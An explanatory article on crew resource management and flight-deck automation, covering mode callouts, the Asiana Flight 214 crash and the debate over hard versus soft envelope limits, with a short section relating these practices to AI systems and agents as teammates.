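# Crew resource management applied to teams of people and AI systems

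## What crew resource management asks of a crew

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training and procedures airlines use to teach crews to operate safely using all their information, equipment and people. It covers how pilots brief each other, check each other's work, voice concerns and take over tasks from an overloaded colleague. CRM and flying skill cannot substitute for each other, according to *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for airlines. US rules require airlines to train pilots and flight attendants in CRM, and hospitals, fire services and merchant shipping have adopted it. Since the 1990s, researchers have also asked whether the same rules could govern work between people and machines, at first flight-deck autopilots and computers and now AI systems.

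Airlines adopted CRM because crews kept crashing aircraft that could still fly. During the 1960s and 1970s, jet engines and better avionics reduced the number of accidents from mechanical failure. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, attributes most new accidents in that period to the crew. In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 kept his DC-8 circling near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he worked on a landing-gear problem. His first officer and flight engineer repeatedly hinted about the fuel. The engines ran out of fuel, the aircraft crashed in a suburb, and ten people died. The investigator noted similarities to earlier accidents, including the loss of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, in which a faulty landing-gear indicator had distracted the crew. US accident investigators then recommended training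 captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. United started the first comprehensive CRM programme in 1981.

The early courses drew on business-school seminars about personality and leadership style, and pilots did not much like them. Airlines gradually shifted the focus to behaviour that an instructor can see and grade, which crews now practise in flight simulators together with their technical skills. The FAA reports that attitudes to teamwork improve after a first course but tend to worsen again without recurrent training.

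Current doctrine, called threat and error management, is based on the expectation that every crew will make mistakes. The crew identifies the threats it can foresee, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, and plans around them. It then catches the errors that happen anyway. If both steps fail, it works to return the aircraft to a safe state. Shively and colleagues describe the second step as an innovation, because earlier generations of pilots suffered professionally and socially for their errors and tended to play them down.

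### Who does what on the flight deck

An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. The captain is usually the pilot in command, who has legal responsibility for the flight and final authority over it. At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The captain and first officer can each take either role, so a first officer may well have to correct the captain, who outranks her. They swap roles with a spoken handover, a spoken acceptance and a short summary of what the aircraft is doing.

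This does not change when the autopilot is engaged. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether by hand or through the automation, and the pilots remain responsible for the flight path. The other pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003) favoured "pilot monitoring" because the old term described what the pilot was not doing and left out the important part of the role.

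Two pilots who have never met can quickly form a working crew because both have trained on the same standard operating procedures. These written, tested sequences specify who does each step, when, and how to confirm it. One kind is the checklist, in which one pilot reads out an item and the other answers with what the instrument or switch shows. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) uses the automatic brake as an example. The answer to "Autobrake" should be the selected setting, because a reply of "set" or "checked" makes the crew less likely to notice a wrong setting.

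A callout is a short standard phrase that one pilot says aloud to tell the other about a change or deviation. During an approach, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high", meaning the instrument shows the aircraft one mark above the proper descent path. The pilot flying replies "correcting" and returns to the path. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, an airline's procedures can direct the pilot monitoring to say "I have control, going around", take the controls and abandon the approach.

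Procedures can also get in the way. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers as the plane passed 10,000 feet, just when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely to arrive. The announcement kept one pilot from following those changes, and the airline dropped the rule.

### The skills

In CRM, communication is complete only when the sender has received feedback. A first officer who hears "set six thousand" repeats the number, and the captain listens to the repetition, where a misheard altitude will first show up. A briefing gives the crew a common plan before a flight or a busy phase of one. The captain might cover the weather and what each person will do if an engine fails, and should leave time for questions. On highly automated aircraft, the FAA recommends that crews also use the briefing to agree on which computer entries the pilots must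 speak aloud and acknowledge. Crews brief again when conditions change and review the flight afterward.

Backup behaviour means shifting work away from whoever has too much. Ordinarily the pilot monitoring handles the radio. If something breaks and the captain has to run a long checklist and arrange a new destination, he may give the first officer both the flying and the radio until the trouble is over. Crews notice the need for such a shift through mutual monitoring, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and state. For example, a first officer who notices that a busy captain has gone quiet asks how he is getting on. People find it hard to keep up this monitoring when errors are rare.

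CRM makes crews more equal but leaves the captain in command. Leadership means using every member well, and how to do that depends on who they are. Close supervision helps a new first officer but can feel condescending to one with more flying hours than the captain. The other members need assertiveness, which means stating a concern clearly and with reasons, even if nobody asks, and pressing it until the crew has resolved it, while staying open to a better argument. The hints about fuel on Flight 173 did not meet this standard.

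The authority gradient, the difference in standing between crew members, makes assertiveness hard. The FAA lists rank, age, gender and organisational culture among the barriers to communication. A steep gradient can keep a junior pilot silent, or make her speak so indirectly that the captain misses the point. Airlines train captains to take a challenge without defensiveness and promise that appropriate questioning will bring no reprisal. They also train the pilot monitoring in levels of assertiveness to use when a first attempt does not settle a concern.

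Most of these skills serve shared awareness, which means that both pilots have the same, correct picture of the flight. Shively and colleagues give the example of two pilots who hear one instruction differently, the first as a descent to 27,000 feet and the second as a descent to 26,000. Each may fly or monitor the descent flawlessly based on the altitude he heard. Shively and colleagues also list decision-making, which requires a crew to compare several options, and adaptability, which is the readiness to drop a plan that no longer makes sense.

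### The autopilot and its modes

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target, and an autothrottle adjusts engine thrust for the same purpose. The flight management computer stores the planned route, calculates the path along it and can supply targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. The flight director calculates the steering that the autopilot carries out.

A mode is the rule that the autopilot or autothrottle is currently following. In altitude hold, the autopilot keeps the aircraft at one height. In vertical speed mode, it keeps a chosen rate of climb or descent. At high altitude the engines may not have enough thrust to sustain the chosen climb, and the aircraft can lose speed as the autopilot continues to command it. An autopilot that is working correctly can therefore fly an aircraft into trouble if the crew has misunderstood its mode. The Flight Safety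 Foundation (2008) published an account of a crew that descended in "flight level change", a mode that did not protect against breaking the altitude restrictions further along the approach. They were at about 9,400 feet, just short of a point they had to cross at 10,000 or above, when one pilot told the other to pull up.

Pilots read the current modes from the flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip on the main display. It separates active modes, which are steering the aircraft now, from armed modes, which will take over when a certain condition is met. Active modes appear in green and armed modes in white on the equipment described in Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*. Other manufacturers show the same distinction with different labels and layouts.

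### One change, step by step

"Verbalize, verify, monitor" is a routine that some airlines use for tasks such as changing the automation settings. One pilot says what he is about to do, the other checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft that is level at 5,000 feet to climb to 9,000. The pilot flying sets 9,000 as the selected altitude and says that he intends to climb in vertical speed mode at 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot monitoring compares this with the clearance she heard and the number in the altitude window, and agrees aloud. The pilot flying presses the button only after she agrees. Both then check the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to confirm that vertical speed mode is active, and watch the altimeter to confirm that the aircraft is climbing. Speaking aloud gives them a chance to catch a misheard clearance, and monitoring the result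 should reveal whether the pilot flying pressed the wrong button.

According to a Garmin manual, *Automatic Flight Control System*, activating vertical speed mode also arms a second mode, altitude capture, without any action by the pilot. Nearly four minutes later, as the aircraft nears 9,000 feet, altitude capture automatically becomes active, begins the level-off and arms a third mode, altitude hold. According to Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026), altitude hold becomes active 50 feet from the selected altitude. One button press has led to two later mode changes that nobody selected, and the only notice of each is a label that moves and flashes for up to ten seconds.

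The crew wanted both of those changes, but a pilot can also change the mode without meaning to. If the controller assigns a new altitude during the capture and a pilot turns the knob to set it, the Garmin autopilot reverts to pitch hold, which keeps the nose at a set angle, and arms capture for the new altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation article includes a 2007 report from a DC-9 captain whose first officer wiped down the autopilot panel at about 34,000 feet and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. Such surprises were familiar by the early 1990s, when *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) included a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

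The spoken routine works poorly when the automation changes mode by itself, because the routine begins with a pilot's intention. No pilot announces the change, so the crew must catch it by monitoring, perhaps minutes after their attention has moved elsewhere. Reading the armed modes aloud at the start can help the crew prepare, provided both pilots know what those modes will do. ACT ARC, a committee of the US aviation community that advises the FAA on airline training, considers calling out a mode less important than understanding its consequences and anticipating the next one.

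### Automation, AI systems and AI agents

The autopilot in this example is fixed-rule automation. Engineers wrote its rules and the manufacturer publishes them, so a pilot can know before take-off that altitude hold will begin 50 feet from the target.

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training on data. Nobody writes the rules that an image-recognition system uses to pick out a runway, or that a language model uses to answer a question about a checklist. The developers can report how often the system was right in their tests, but they cannot give the pilot a complete account of what it will do.

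An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. For example, an agent planning a diversion might look up the weather, work out the fuel, compare airports and send a new route to the airline's dispatcher, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one.

Proposals to extend CRM to machines cover a wide range of systems. Shively and colleagues describe automation as moving from simple tools toward "cognitive agents" that can suggest a course of action and monitor the pilot. They adopt a definition of the human-autonomy team as people and automated systems that depend on each other and coordinate to finish a task. This definition does not specify how the system acquired its behaviour. That breadth makes the proposals widely applicable but also harder to test, because a practice that works with one kind of machine may not be possible with another. For example,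 a crew can call out an autopilot's modes because there are only a few and each is named on a display, but a language model has no equivalent display.

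## Monitoring the automation and calling out its mode changes

The pilot monitoring checks both the other pilot and the automation. The FAA's 2017 circular on monitoring describes this checking as potentially the last line of defence against an accident. The pilot monitoring continuously tracks the aircraft's current and projected path and its energy, which is its combination of speed and height. She speaks up when a mode or the aircraft's movement differs from what the crew expected. She compares the nose angle and engine power with the performance they normally produce, a check that does not depend on any mode label. Because a display may be wrong, she also looks for other evidence to confirm or contradict it.

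The pilot flying also corrects the pilot monitoring. At some airlines, the pilot monitoring selects the modes when the pilot flying is steering by hand with the flight director on. If the pilot monitoring misses one, the pilot flying says, "Approach mode still isn't armed. Arm approach, please."

The FAA wants each airline to specify how large a deviation must be before the pilot monitoring calls it out, what she says, and when she takes over. It reports that airline manuals do not always clearly define the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring.

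Monitoring is hard even for conscientious pilots. Lapses usually produce no signal, so pilots often do not know that their monitoring has got worse. Time pressure can lead to what the FAA calls "looking without seeing", and boredom and complacency cause lapses in quiet periods. The FAA therefore advises pilots to learn which parts of a flight are most prone to deviations and to do other tasks at other times. For example, a pilot who expects to level off in a minute can leave the paperwork until afterwards.

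### How a mode callout works

In a mode callout, a pilot selects a mode, reads the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to see which mode has actually engaged, and says its name aloud. The other pilot confirms it from the display. Both then watch to see whether the aircraft responds as it should in that mode.

The pilot has to read the mode name from the FMA because the button shows only what he asked for. The buttons are on the mode control panel, away from the FMA, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk on Boeing's mode awareness research, lists that separation among the reasons pilots lose track of the automation. A pilot who presses a button and announces its name without looking at the FMA is announcing only what he intended. If the autopilot has done something else, he misleads the other pilot too.

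ACT ARC, the FAA's advisory committee on airline training, gives a worked example in *Recommendation 16-3*. An Airbus is descending on autopilot, and its airline requires callouts only for non-standard modes and at certain critical moments. A controller clears the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the clearance back, and the pilot flying acknowledges it, sets the altitude, points to it on the display and says "5,000". The pilot monitoring checks the number, points to it and repeats it. The pilot flying then selects a descent mode and checks that it has engaged. He says nothing if the mode is open descent, the usual one at this airline, but says the name of any other mode. Either way, the pilot monitoring checks the mode and the flight path herself.

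A thousand feet above the target altitude, one pilot says "6,000 for 5,000". When altitude capture engages, one pilot reads "alt star" from the FMA and the other confirms it. When altitude hold engages a little later, both check it silently.

In this example, the descent mode is a commanded mode change because a pilot selected it. The captures and the level-off are uncommanded because the automation made them when the aircraft reached a certain height. A crew can expect an uncommanded change and brief it in advance, as here. Uncommanded changes are troublesome when they are side effects of something a pilot did for another reason, such as moving a thrust lever. Nothing prompts a callout for these, so somebody has to notice that the label has changed before anyone can call it out.

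Pilots who miss a mode change can end up in mode confusion, meaning they are wrong about which mode is in force or what it will do. The result is often an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Sarter and Woods collected accounts of such surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320. Their earlier report, from 1993, included early work on mode errors and described a wider pattern in which poorly fitted technology makes new demands on its users, mostly when they are busiest. A pilot may have plenty of attention to spare for the FMA in cruise and almost none on a difficult approach, when the modes change more often.

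### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash in part to a mode change that none of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed.

The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. The pilot monitoring, an experienced 777 captain, was in command and on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in a real 777 without an electronic glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path. He said he felt stressed about it.

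A controller asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal path. To lose height faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode he expected to reduce thrust and let the aircraft descend and slow down. But less than a minute earlier, he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, ready for a climb if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation started a climb.

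Asiana's procedures called for the pilot flying to announce the mode he selected, but he did not. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that the pilot monitoring was probably attending to the flaps at that moment and did not notice the selection.

To stop the climb, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. On older models, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explained, a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust temporarily. HOLD is more convenient because the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and lets him control them. The mode change was therefore an uncommanded side effect of the pilot's attempt to stop the climb. The FMA marked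 the change for ten seconds.

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk in which Cox and his fellow investigator William Bramble described what the crew had been thinking. All three pilots missed the change to HOLD, and the crew believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. The pilot flying thought it would resume control after he moved the levers by hand, and that it would "wake up" and add power if the speed fell too low. The 777 had such a feature, but it was not available in HOLD.

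The crew nearly undid the error by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning one back on. If both had been off at once with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. The pilot monitoring operated both switches, but the two flight directors were never off at the same time.

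Asiana required the approach to be stable at 500 feet, meaning on the right path at the right speed, with suitable thrust and rate of descent. The airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, which looked acceptable on its own, but the thrust was at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The crew should have abandoned the approach. Neither pilot made a callout at 500 feet, and the speed kept falling.

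Bramble said that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and that the pilot flying took at least 24. The pilot monitoring said "speed" at 90 feet, with the aircraft at 110 knots, and added full thrust, but by then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilots' workload and roles help to explain the silence. They were configuring the aircraft late, running a checklist and prompting the controller for clearance to land. Because this was a training flight, the instructor initiated more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would and the trainee deferred to him more than usual, which disrupted the normal pattern of selections and callouts. These roles also affected the decision to abandon the landing, because each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the maneuver. The trainee had also not trimmed the aircraft, so he was already pulling on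 the control column with 15 or 20 pounds of force and was less likely to notice the few extra pounds needed as the speed fell.

Asiana put more of the blame on the aircraft. According to AIN (2014), an aviation news service, the airline said that the aircraft gave "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed, and that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover. The NTSB placed the crew's handling and monitoring first among the causes but accepted part of this argument. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and the inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It also found that the low-speed alert was suited to cruising flight and not to an approach.

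### How often crews miss things

Mumaw's talk described an experiment that Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois designed to find out what pilots look at. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, each flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers tracked their eyes and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards. They also built problems into the flight, including changes of clearance that took the aircraft out of its planned descent mode. At three points, they artificially changed a label on the FMA, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice.

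The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The experiment thus distinguished a pilot who does not see "HOLD" on the display from one who sees it without realising that nothing is now controlling the speed, although the two failures look alike from outside. The researchers found that hard-to-read automation and gaps in the pilots' knowledge both contributed. Because the other pilot in the simulator was working with the experimenters, the study measured how well individual pilots monitor and could not show how much an ordinary colleague would have caught.

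Other evidence suggests that a colleague does not always catch the mistake. The FAA reports that researchers studying working crews, accidents and lesser incidents have repeatedly found weaknesses in how pilots monitor and cross-check. High workload, distraction and inattention can cause monitoring errors, and on Flight 214 both pilots' workload rose at once.

### Whether saying the mode makes a pilot aware of it

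Airbus and Boeing both recommend that crews announce mode changes. The reasoning is that a pilot must look at the display to name the new mode, and that saying it alerts the other pilot. There is some support for this, as ACT ARC reports that crews in trials were more aware of the modes when they called out every change.

Airlines told an earlier working group on flight-deck automation that calling out everything was a burden and that crews missed callouts when the workload rose. Observers on airline flights saw the same thing, particularly near airports, where some crews deliberately skipped callouts. Researchers also found crews using their own varied methods instead of the company's. Some airlines that had required a spoken exchange for every change went back to their old procedures or shortened the list of required callouts.

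ACT ARC therefore compared callouts with the alternatives. A pilot can point at the new label, which works when the other pilot is occupied, but a busy crew may drop that habit too. Each pilot can check the display silently, which keeps the flight deck quiet, but a colleague or examiner can't tell whether the check took place. The committee thought a mixture might work best, with crews staying silent about changes they had briefed and expected, and speaking when a change was unexpected or came at a critical moment, such as an abandoned landing. Airlines that had tried this reported that it took extra training, and they were still assessing the results.

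Whichever method an airline chooses, ACT ARC considers understanding a mode more important than calling it out. In Recommendation 16-3, it asks pilots to know each mode as well as if they were flying the same manoeuvre by hand.

Flight 214 supports both sides of this argument. If the pilot flying had said "flight level change", the instructor might have looked up from the flaps and seen that the selected altitude was above the aircraft. The NTSB evidently thought the procedure worth keeping, since it recommended that Asiana reinforce callouts for selections on the mode control panel. But someone would have had to notice the HOLD label before calling it out, and the callout would have helped only if one of the three pilots had known that HOLD disabled the autothrottle's automatic engagement. Otherwise, the pilot flying could have heard the word and still relied on that protection.

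Teaching pilots more about the system is not enough either. One of Asiana's ground instructors told investigators that he had warned his students, including the pilot flying, about this exception. He called it an "anomaly", and Cox said that Asiana neither changed its manuals nor raised the matter with Boeing. The pilot had apparently heard about the exception in class but did not use that knowledge on a stressful approach. Pilots therefore need callouts to draw their attention to the mode and enough knowledge to see why it matters. The evidence supports a short list of callouts that crews will still make under pressure, although these studies have not established which callouts it should include.

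### Training the pilots and changing the displays

Pilots learn much of what they know about the automation after training. Mumaw complained in 2000 that courses for new aircraft taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why it behaved as it did and when to use each mode. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the system until they had flown passengers for about three months.

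*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-hour course that taught monitoring as an active investigation. The course taught pilots to ask what they most needed to know about the flight, find the evidence, decide whether anyone needed to act, and share what they learned even when all was well. A pilot approaching an altitude restriction, for example, would ask whether the aircraft was going to meet it, compare the projected path with the required height, and speak up if the two did not match.

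Nineteen first officers from a large US airline each acted as the pilot monitoring in a Boeing 737 simulator before and after the course. The captain was secretly working with the researchers. He followed a script in which he chose unsuitable modes, asked for flaps when the aircraft was too fast and did little to correct his own mistakes. The researchers scored the first officers on 15 such problems, from one (clearly unacceptable) to four (ideal).

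Mean scores rose from 2.80 before the course to 3.23 after it. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Results differed sharply from problem to problem. When the captain wrongly engaged a mode called level change, nine of the 18 pilots with a valid result received the lowest score and nine received the highest. When he failed to arm the approach mode, all 18 responded acceptably, but 14 fell short of the ideal response. Pilots with more hours tended to do slightly worse before the course, although the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

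The improvement is encouraging but hard to attribute to the course. Every pilot practised in the simulator for an hour before the second test, and no control group practised without taking the course. The second test also followed almost immediately, with the same error-prone captain, so some pilots may have learned to watch him. The study did not test whether the benefit lasts for months on ordinary flights, where captains make fewer mistakes.

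The researchers also tracked the pilots' eyes. On the four problems they examined closely, successful pilots seemed to change where they looked to suit the problem, while unsuccessful ones looked in much the same places each time. The groups were small, but the pattern fits how the course teaches monitoring. A pilot who scans the instruments in a fixed pattern may look at the FMA regularly without ever asking what the mode will do next.

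The other remedy is to change the aircraft. The NTSB called for simpler automation and for a low-energy alert designed for approaches, which would take account of speed, height and the time the engines need to build up thrust. Even trained crews can fail to work out what the autothrottle is doing, and the alert would let them respond to falling speed without working that out first. However, it would not identify the mode that had caused the problem, and it would come later than a callout made when the mode changed.

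Redesign is slow, and airlines have meanwhile been training pilots to cope with designs that the industry already knew were confusing. ACT ARC blames manufacturers for much of the difficulty, because they created so many modes with such complicated connections between them. But it expected even minor improvements to take a long time, and existing aircraft to remain in service for the foreseeable future. Boeing had reached a similar position in 2000, when Mumaw presented training as the short-term measure and new displays as the longer-term one.

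When a pilot hands over the controls and his colleague does not accept aloud, he knows that the handover has failed and keeps flying. On Flight 214, responsibility for the airspeed passed from the autothrottle to the crew with a change of label on a display. The system did not require the pilots to acknowledge the change and could not detect that all three had missed it. The designers relied on the crew to notice the label, but it changed when the crew was too busy to look.

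## Hard and soft limits: whether pilot or automation has the last word

Flight 214 crashed after the automation stopped controlling the speed and no pilot noticed. On some aircraft, the automation can also block or resist the pilot's control inputs. Manufacturers have disagreed since the 1980s about how far automation should limit the pilot, a question that affects the final authority of the pilot in command.

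On an older airliner, cables and hydraulic machinery connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Engineers can therefore program the computers to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speed, angle of attack, bank and load in which it can fly safely. This is called envelope protection. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pilots express load in g. At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

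Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed, while the Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by using more force.

### The two designs

According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014), an Airbus A350 pilot cannot raise the nose more than 30 degrees, lower it more than 15 degrees or bank more than 67 degrees while the flight control system is working normally. If the pilot banks past 33 degrees and releases the stick, the aircraft rolls back towards 33. The computers also limit load, but the FAA required Airbus to leave the pilot at least 2.5 g for pulling up and minus 1 g for pushing down with the flaps retracted, and 2 g and zero with them extended. It also required the limits to allow 66 degrees of bank with the flaps up, and any nose angle needed in an emergency. The bank and load limits are consistent because a level turn requires a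 load of 1/cos(bank angle), or about 2.5 g at 66 degrees.

The angle-of-attack limit varies because the angle at which a wing stalls depends on the flaps and the speed. The computers hold the aircraft just short of the stall however far back the pilot pulls the stick. A related function, alpha-floor, applies full thrust at high angles of attack, and the FAA requires that it not interfere with normal manoeuvring.

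Airbus calls this state normal law. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists two lesser states, alternate law and direct law, as well as a mechanical backup. Certain failures, such as the loss of reliable airspeed data, put the system into alternate or direct law, which removes some or all of the hard limits.

In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, distinguished between envelope protection, which deters a pilot from crossing a boundary, and envelope limiting, which prevents the pilot from doing so. He placed the 777, which Boeing wanted to handle like its older aircraft, in the first group. When a pilot banks past about 35 degrees, a motor turns the control wheel back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder than the motor. The control column likewise becomes much heavier when the pilot tries to fly too slowly or too fast. A switch on the overhead panel disconnects the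 main flight computers and, with them, the envelope protection.

Hardware may have influenced the choice between hard and soft limits as much as principle did. A 777 pilot holds a large wheel and column that moves a long way and can push back against the pilot, while an Airbus pilot holds a small sidestick. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) mentions unpublished research suggesting that increasing resistance does not work well on small sticks, so Airbus may have had no alternative to hard limits. Rogers was an A320 captain who chaired a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union that made the most detailed case against hard limits.

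### The case for hard limits

A crew about to hit a hill needs the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, within seconds. On an aircraft with conventional controls, the pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose at about three degrees a second until it is 15 to 20 degrees up, then tries to hold it where the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column near the stall, just begins to operate. Pulling too fast may damage the aircraft, and pulling too far will stall it. On an Airbus, the pilot applies full thrust and holds the stick all the way back, and the computers prevent the aircraft from exceeding the best angle of attack or the maximum load.

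Whether limits are hard or soft can affect the outcome of an emergency. In 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while its crew was trying to climb away. Investigators calculated that with perfect control of the angle of attack, the aircraft could have cleared the point of impact by 300 feet. Rogers opposed Airbus's limits but accepted that a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference.

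The argument assumes that a frightened pilot will pull fully and at once. A crew that pulls gently out of habit gets little from the protection. The FAA thought pilots used to load limiting might feel freer to pull fully, because they know the computers protect the structure and because the stick is light. But pilots have to trust the limits first, and Rogers found that no US operator of Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft was following the manufacturer's full-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent.

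The habit of pulling the stick fully back also becomes dangerous when the limits are gone. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, which removed the normal stall protection. The pilot flying kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. Investigators could not establish that he was relying on the missing protection.

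Supporters of hard limits also argue that mistakes beyond the boundary are fatal. A pilot who stalls near the ground is too low to recover, and one who breaks a wing cannot recover. Rogers replied that the 2.5 g limit is well short of the load at which the structure fails. Regulations require a 50% margin, so the structure must withstand about 3.8 g. For an A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds, that is a total force of about 636,600 pounds (169,750 × 2.5 × 1.5). Once the aircraft has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, it would reach that force only at 4.9 g (636,600 ÷ 130,000).

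Rogers acknowledged that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure. The calculation assumes that only total lift can break the aircraft. But an engine, for example, gets no lighter as the fuel burns, and at 4.9 g it pulls on its mountings with 4.9 times its weight. A pilot who exceeds the limit does not know how much margin is left. He may still be right to exceed it, since, as Rogers joked, hitting the ground does more harm to the structure than pulling too hard (Aviation Today, 1999).

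### The case for soft limits

Rogers mainly argued that designers cannot foresee every situation and that the pilot may have information the computers lack. In September 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and skimmed along the water. Its computers allowed the main braking devices, including reverse thrust, only after sensing weight on both main wheels. This rule was wrong for those conditions. The pilots knew they were on the runway and the sensors worked correctly, but the wheels carried too little weight to meet the rule, so braking was delayed and the aircraft ran out of runway before it could stop.

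The designers of the F-16 fighter gave it hard limits but did not predict a deep stall that it later entered in flight. The software did not allow the pilot enough control movement to recover, so he had to eject. The F-16 later received a manual override.

An override, however, lets pilots make the mistake that the designers were trying to prevent. Engineers locked out reverse thrust in flight because it can destroy an aircraft. Rogers was right that preventing pilot error can introduce designer error, but designers have to weigh the unforeseen emergency against the ordinary mistakes that the lock prevents.

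Sensors also fail. Rogers reported that lightning had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place, which gave the computers false readings. If the computers wrongly calculate that an aircraft is about to stall, a hard limit could stop the pilot from slowing down enough to land. But a soft limit relies on the same sensors, so false data would make the column heavy and set off warnings, and the pilot would have to decide quickly whether to believe them. Sensor failures are therefore also a reason to check the data better. The 777 compares several sources for critical readings, usually taking the middle value of three, and drops its envelope protection if it loses too much information.

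The legal argument starts from US regulations, which give the pilot in command responsibility and final authority. Rogers quoted Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, asking whether a pilot has that authority if software restricts his controls when he is about to hit something. On this view, an airline should not hold a captain responsible for an outcome that the aircraft kept him from changing.

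A pilot's final authority has always had limits. Every aircraft has mechanical stops, as Rogers conceded, and no pilot can demand 90 degrees of elevator. CRM lets a first officer take over from an unresponsive captain, but she does so aloud, and he can answer. Envelope protection can act without this exchange, which makes the captain's responsibility harder to exercise. The FAA acknowledges that these functions can restrict manoeuvring and introduce unfamiliar behaviour.

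A soft limit keeps the pilot involved only if he notices the resistance. The trainee on Flight 214 would have had trouble noticing it because he was already pulling against an untrimmed column.

### Terrain escapes compared in flight

Rogers's committee tested the two designs by flying simulated terrain escapes in a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle and an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots applied a set control movement, but when they adjusted the controls to reach a target, they reached it sooner and more consistently in the A330. They needed no special training to pull the A330's stick fully back. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, which shortened the time it spent below its starting height but did not necessarily reduce the height it lost.

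The committee nevertheless preferred the 777's soft limits, a judgement it called subjective, because an emergency might arise that the designers had not foreseen. Its measurements favour hard limits in a terrain escape, but it did not test the kind of emergency that motivated its preference. The pilots also knew that the terrain escape was coming, so the tests could not show how much a startled crew would hesitate. A hard limit should help most when a crew hesitates in this way.

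Rogers recommended combining the designs. The pilot would normally pull against a hard limit and get the best protected performance, but could press a button to remove the limit in an emergency. McDonnell Douglas had already built something similar into the throttles of the MD-90. Its engines normally gave 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust each, depending on the version, and a pilot could get more than 30,000 by pushing the throttles through a bar.

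### China Airlines 006 and US Airways 1549

Defenders of soft limits often cite a Boeing 747SP that fell more than 30,000 feet and landed safely. In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft slowed while the crew tried to restart the engine. The autopilot could use the ailerons and spoilers to keep the wings level but could not use the rudder. After the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled further to the right and dived into cloud. He brought it under control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft had major structural damage, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

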